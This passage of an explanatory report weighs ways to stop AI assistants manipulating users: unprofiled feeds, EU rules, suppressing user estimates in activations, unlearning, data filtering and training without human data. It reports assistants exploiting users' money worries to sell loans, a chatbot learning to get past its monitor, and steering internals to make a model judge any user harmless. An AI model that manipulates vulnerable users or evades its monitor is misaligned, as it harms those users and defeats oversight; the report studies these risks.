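A company can offer such a feed and still make it tiresome to use. Facebook and Instagram used to return people to the profiled feed whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section of it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta over this, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to keep each user's choice of feed. As Fabbri explains in *Ineffective by design* (2026), the court reasoned that making people choose repeatedly wears them down and infringes their autonomy. Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026, lost its appeal in March and then took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta seemed to be complying. Another campaign group, EDRi, has filed a complaint that YouTube hides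 its unprofiled option in complex menus.

There is no good public figure for how many people use these feeds. According to Fabbri, the European Commission invited bids in August 2025 for research into, among other things, how often users switch. Indirect evidence suggests that use depends heavily on design. About a quarter of the American X users in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had been using the chronological feed, which X offers next to the algorithmic one. Optional tools that take more effort to find are used much less. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* cites internal documents showing that only 1.5% of TikTok users turned on screen-time breaks over one year.

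Defaults also affect what users choose. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice* reports an experiment on a simulated platform in which 24% of participants chose to see less sensitive content when neither option was preselected, but only 15% did when the option to see all content was preselected. Participants whom the default had steered away from the restricted option were no more likely than others to change their choice later. A right to an unprofiled feed will probably protect few people if they have to find and select it themselves.

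Switching to an unprofiled feed also doesn't necessarily delete the user's profile. Guidelines from the EDPB (2025), the EU's joint body of data protection authorities, advise platforms to stop collecting and processing personal data for profiling while the unprofiled option is on. Otherwise, the platform would have an up-to-date profile when the user switched back.

Turning off a chatbot's memory mainly limits it to what it can learn about the user in one conversation, because it starts learning again as soon as the user types. This stops it from waiting for the user to have a bad day or learning over months which appeals work on them, but nobody knows how much protection that gives.

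The restriction's main drawback is inconvenience. People have to explain their circumstances again each time, and an assistant can't remind them of what they decided last month. The restriction also has a benefit, because profiles made models more likely to accept claims they should have challenged.

Many ways of influencing people need no data about them. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the European Commission made a preliminary finding in February 2026 that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. The Commission listed infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The first three would work even if TikTok had no information about the user.

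### Prohibiting manipulative uses

Lawmakers can also prohibit certain uses of the data without removing it. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities arising from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans cover systems that materially distort behaviour even if that was not their objective, but only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

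A chatbot that persuaded people in debt to take out ruinous loans might well meet this test. A recommender that gradually narrowed someone's interests would be a much harder case, because a regulator would have to show both that the system had distorted the person's behaviour and that the harm was significant. Unlike deleting profiles, the ban covers general tactics as well as personalised ones, but it depends on someone detecting the manipulation.

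On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would prohibit traders from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also ban advertising based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or religion. Personalised prices would be banned if they are likely to harm minors and other vulnerable people. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising does not include it. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions.

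The proposal doesn't require traders to process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable. This avoids giving them a new reason to profile people, but the protection applies only when the trader already has the information. A shop with no user models can't knowingly charge a confused customer more or treat that customer with more care.

### Suppressing inferences inside the model

If a chatbot can work out someone's income from a conversation, developers could let it read the conversation but interfere with the estimate. Probes can locate an attribute as a direction in the model's activations, and the simplest way to suppress it is to subtract the component of the activations along that direction.

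Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method and its main difficulty. Suppose the activations are (2, 1) and the income direction is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives an income reading of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has an income reading of 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. But if the first number alone also represented how much schooling the user had, the subtraction would unintentionally lower that reading from 2 to 0.8.

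Holmov and colleagues measured how far such changes spread when they overwrote an estimate instead of erasing it. They tested 13 attributes, including gender, education, the user's intentions and trust in AI, in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. Their method compresses the activations at one layer into 128 numbers that preserve nearly everything a simple probe can detect about the user. To change an estimate from "male" to "female", they calculated the average difference between the two groups in those 128 numbers and added it back into the model.

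On Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of answers to multiple-choice questions about the targeted attribute, compared with 13% for a random vector of the same size. But it also changed 37% of answers about the other 12 attributes. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because a model that revises its estimate of someone's education might sensibly revise other estimates too. Still, a developer trying to hide one fact would disturb many others. Qwen3-8B was even more sensitive, and random vectors alone changed 27% of its answers.

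These percentages describe the model's estimates of the user. They don't show whether its advice on tax or medicine became worse, and there is little evidence on that. A company would need to measure it before using the method in a product. Erasing an estimate could harm the advice less than replacing it with a false one, but it could harm it more if the model has never operated without an estimate.

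It is also hard to check that a model's estimate of a user has been removed. Many earlier probes were trained on messages in which users stated their attributes or gave a stereotyped hint. Holmov and colleagues trained a probe of this kind, which scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar messages, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. A developer relying on such a probe might find no income estimate in ordinary chats and wrongly conclude that the model had none.

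The conversation also stays in the model's context, so later layers can infer the attribute again from the same words. Developers can suppress only the attributes they think to list, and they are unlikely to list favourite colour, which identified gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

The most serious drawback of removing user modelling is that it would make the system less safe. Holmov and colleagues changed whether a model refused a harmful request by changing only its estimate of the user's intent. Without such an estimate, a model would have to either refuse or help both a toxicologist and a would-be poisoner who made the same request. The finding also shows that someone with access to the model's internals could use the same technique to make it judge any user harmless.

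An alternative to suppressing the user model is to let users control it. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that displays a chatbot's estimates of its user and lets the user change them. People who tried it particularly liked being able to correct the chatbot when it was wrong about them. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to the accuracy of its estimates, and one said that a correct estimate was a reason to trust it more. But a chatbot with accurate estimates may still act against the user's interests, and a dashboard that builds trust could make a manipulative chatbot more effective.

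### Unlearning what a model knows

Neither of these measures affects a chatbot's knowledge of people in general. Developers can try to remove that through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a particular body of knowledge from a finished model. They typically assemble one set of texts covering what should be removed and another covering what should be kept, then adjust the model until it does badly on the first set while its behaviour on the second stays the same.

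Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, uses training to push the model's activations on the texts to be forgotten towards a direction at right angles to the original one, so that the rest of the model can no longer use them.

Researchers have developed these methods mostly to remove dangerous scientific knowledge, and the knowledge tends to come back easily. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing safeguards of this type. In their own tests, circuit breaking quickly failed even when the further training used Wikipedia text unrelated to the forgotten subject. The model cannot have relearned biology from those articles, so the knowledge must still have been there. They also quote Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" around an ability without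 altering it.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to stop models from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. They flagged every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, about 8% of the main training data. In the strictest version, they removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last part of training and kept the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

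The filtered models knew far less about the targeted subject, scoring no better than chance on one type of test, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much training as the unlearning methods withstood. This training took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, so a determined group could do it, and a longer attempt might restore the knowledge.

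The filtered models still answered well when a question came with a scientific abstract that contained the answer, so a search tool could restore much of the knowledge that the filter had removed. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. But nothing the researchers tried withstood further training combined with supplied text.

No one appears to have published a similar experiment on knowledge of human psychology. It would be much harder, mainly because texts about pathogens are rare and contain distinctive words, whereas almost everything people write reveals something about how people think. A restaurant review shows what annoys customers, and a thriller depends on its author knowing what frightens readers.

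Filtering training data works less well when the unwanted material is common, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 documents contain hazardous biology, and a filter catches 95% of them without removing anything else. On average, half a hazardous document gets through, which is about 0.05% of what remains. Now suppose 900 of every 1,000 documents reveal something about human behaviour, and the filter is just as accurate. It removes 855 documents, so the developer loses most of the training data, but the model can still learn about people from 45 of the 145 documents left, or 31%.

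A narrower filter would be practical. Developers could remove sales manuals, interrogation handbooks, seduction guides and accounts of how confidence tricks work from the training data. The model would still learn a great deal about people from novels and forums, so this would test whether explicit instruction in manipulation matters. The tactics that Sabour and colleagues gave their chatbot made almost no difference, perhaps because it had already learned them in training, or because a hidden aim and ordinary fluency were enough. A filtered model could help show which explanation is right. If it manipulated people just as well, the filter would be a waste of effort.

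It would also be hard to measure whether the removal had worked. Exam questions can test biological knowledge, though even these can mislead, since always picking the longest answer on the standard test would score 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. A model's knowledge of people shows mainly in how it behaves in conversation, so it might fail a psychology exam and still flatter a user very effectively.

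O'Brien and colleagues suggest an arrangement that could be adapted here. A provider that keeps control of its model could train it without the sensitive knowledge, then give it access to a database of that knowledge only when serving trusted users. A counselling service might get access to material on grief, while a shopping assistant would not. This would only work if the model really lacked that knowledge without the database.

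### Training without human data

Some systems never learn from people. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned by playing against itself. It chose moves by searching through possible continuations, and training made it more likely to choose moves like those the search had favoured and better at predicting who would win. Nobody had to judge its moves, because the rules determine who has won. It beat the strongest existing programs at all three games.

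Formal mathematics offers a similar substitute for human judgement, because a program can check each step of a proof. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads. Its language model learned from 100 million synthetic examples, without any human proofs.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described a more ambitious version called "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train an advanced system only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would keep it in a closed environment and inspect its internal workings to check that it was not modelling anything outside. Such a system might help invent new materials or medical technology without needing a model of the people who would use them.

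Keeping human information out of even these subjects takes some care. Mathematicians wrote the libraries of formal proofs, choosing and naming the theorems and often adding comments. AlphaProof, another DeepMind system from 2024, was first trained on human-written code and mathematical text. By late 2026 the leading mathematical systems were general language models, which learn from human writing of every kind. A laboratory that used no human data would give up the most successful method, even in a field that seems to suit the restriction.

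A system trained without human data may still learn to deceive. The poker program Pluribus, which beat professional players in 2019, learned to bluff by playing against copies of itself. It had no knowledge of human fear or greed, but misleading an opponent is useful in poker whether or not the opponent is human. A system trained among other artificial agents could similarly learn that hiding information is useful, and then hide it from people.

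A general assistant can't be built this way because language is human data. An assistant asked to "find somewhere quiet for my mother's birthday" has to understand that the restaurant should also be pleasant, open on the day and probably not too far away. People can't write down every such requirement, and *Thoughts on Human Models* notes that they usually leave out something they care about when they try to specify a task explicitly. Generating artificial conversations doesn't avoid the problem, since the program that generates them will have learned from people.

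The same essay raises the possibility of reusing some safety methods without human models by replacing human feedback with an independent algorithm. A proof checker can do this in mathematics, but no known algorithm can determine whether advice about a family quarrel was good.

### The loan offer under each restriction

The example of the lonely man with money worries shows how much each restriction would help. Suppose the company that owns his assistant has secretly instructed it to sell high-interest loans.

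Without a profile or memory, an assistant has no record that a user had a bad week or turned down a loan on Tuesday. But if he writes at eleven at night that his car has broken down and he is too ashamed to ask his brother for money, he has revealed what he needs, when he is worrying about it and why he won't ask his brother. In the experiment with company assistants, most models used a customer's money trouble as a sales argument after a single message of this sort.

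If a company suppressed its assistant's estimate of a user's finances, the assistant might stop assuming that he was poor, but it could still read that he couldn't pay for a repair. It could also use tactics that don't depend on the user, such as quoting a low weekly payment instead of the total cost. The company would also have to keep the suppression in place against its own commercial interest, and could remove it at any time.

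An assistant trained without texts on persuasion might make clumsier sales pitches at first. If the company then rewarded it for completed sales, it would learn from customers what had been filtered out of its training data. Someone could also put a sales manual into its instructions, just as O'Brien and colleagues restored a model's biological knowledge by giving it an abstract.

A system trained without human data couldn't talk to users, but a much simpler program could still decide when to show them advertisements. Suppose it sends 10,000 offers at noon and 10,000 at eleven at night, and 100 people accept the first batch and 200 the second. It will start sending more offers at night, though it has no information about people being tired or frightened then. Those acceptances are technically human data, so a ban on learning from such data would have to cover everything the system learns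 in use.

All of the restrictions leave the instruction to sell in place. Removing knowledge makes the assistant worse at pursuing the company's aim, but the greater this effect, the less useful the assistant is to a man who needs help with his debts.

### What people would lose

An assistant needs some of the same abilities to help a user as to manipulate him. The loneliness and worry that make him a promising customer are also signs that he might need support. If severe vulnerability were as common as in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, it would appear in about 10,000 conversations a week on a service that handles three million. A chatbot without memory could still notice someone who spoke plainly about suicide, but not someone whose messages had become bleaker over a month. If developers suppressed its estimates of users' moods, it might miss the plain statement too.

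Teaching would suffer in a different way, because a tutor needs to infer what a pupil believes. A pupil who writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has probably added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. A good tutor infers this mistaken rule and shows why it fails, for example by pointing out that 2/5 is less than the 1/2 the pupil started with. That inference is a small user model that need not outlast the lesson. Withholding stored data would therefore do little damage within one lesson, but suppressing such inferences would leave the tutor repeating the standard explanation.

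An assistant that acts for people also has to anticipate what they would object to. If the man asks it to cut his spending, it could cancel his walking club membership, which costs little and is his only contact with other people. To realise that he would mind, the assistant has to combine that fact about him with an understanding of loneliness. It should probably ask before taking large or irreversible actions, but if it asked before every step, it would save him little effort.

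Detecting manipulation takes knowledge of people as well. Someone judging whether a reply exploits a customer's anxiety has to know how anxiety affects people. Some protections against preference shifts need user models too.

Developers could give detailed knowledge of people to a monitor that only raises alarms, and withhold that knowledge from the assistant that deals with customers. But the assistant still needs much of it for ordinary conversation. If developers also train the assistant against the monitor's verdicts, it may learn to get past the monitor, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot got past its filter.

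Removing user modelling does the least damage to products that need to know little about the user. Protein models and search engines for train times, for example, work well without it. The losses are greatest in counselling, teaching and personal advice, where people also reveal the weaknesses that a manipulator could use.

| Restriction | What it removes | How it can return | Main cost | Influence still possible |
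|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding data | Stored profiles and memories | The user's own messages, location and followed accounts | Repeated explanations and no awareness of long-term decline | General tactics and anything the user reveals in the conversation |
| Suppressing inferences | Selected estimates of the user's traits | Fresh inference from the same text, or traits nobody listed | Disturbed estimates of other traits and poorer judgement of intent | General tactics and weaknesses the user states outright |
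| Unlearning or filtering | Part of the general human model | Further training, supplied texts and feedback from users | Poor understanding of requests if the filter is broad | Tactics learned from ordinary writing or by trial and error |
| Training without human data | Nearly all knowledge of people | Human-written problems and learning during use | No general assistant | Trial and error once people's responses become feedback |
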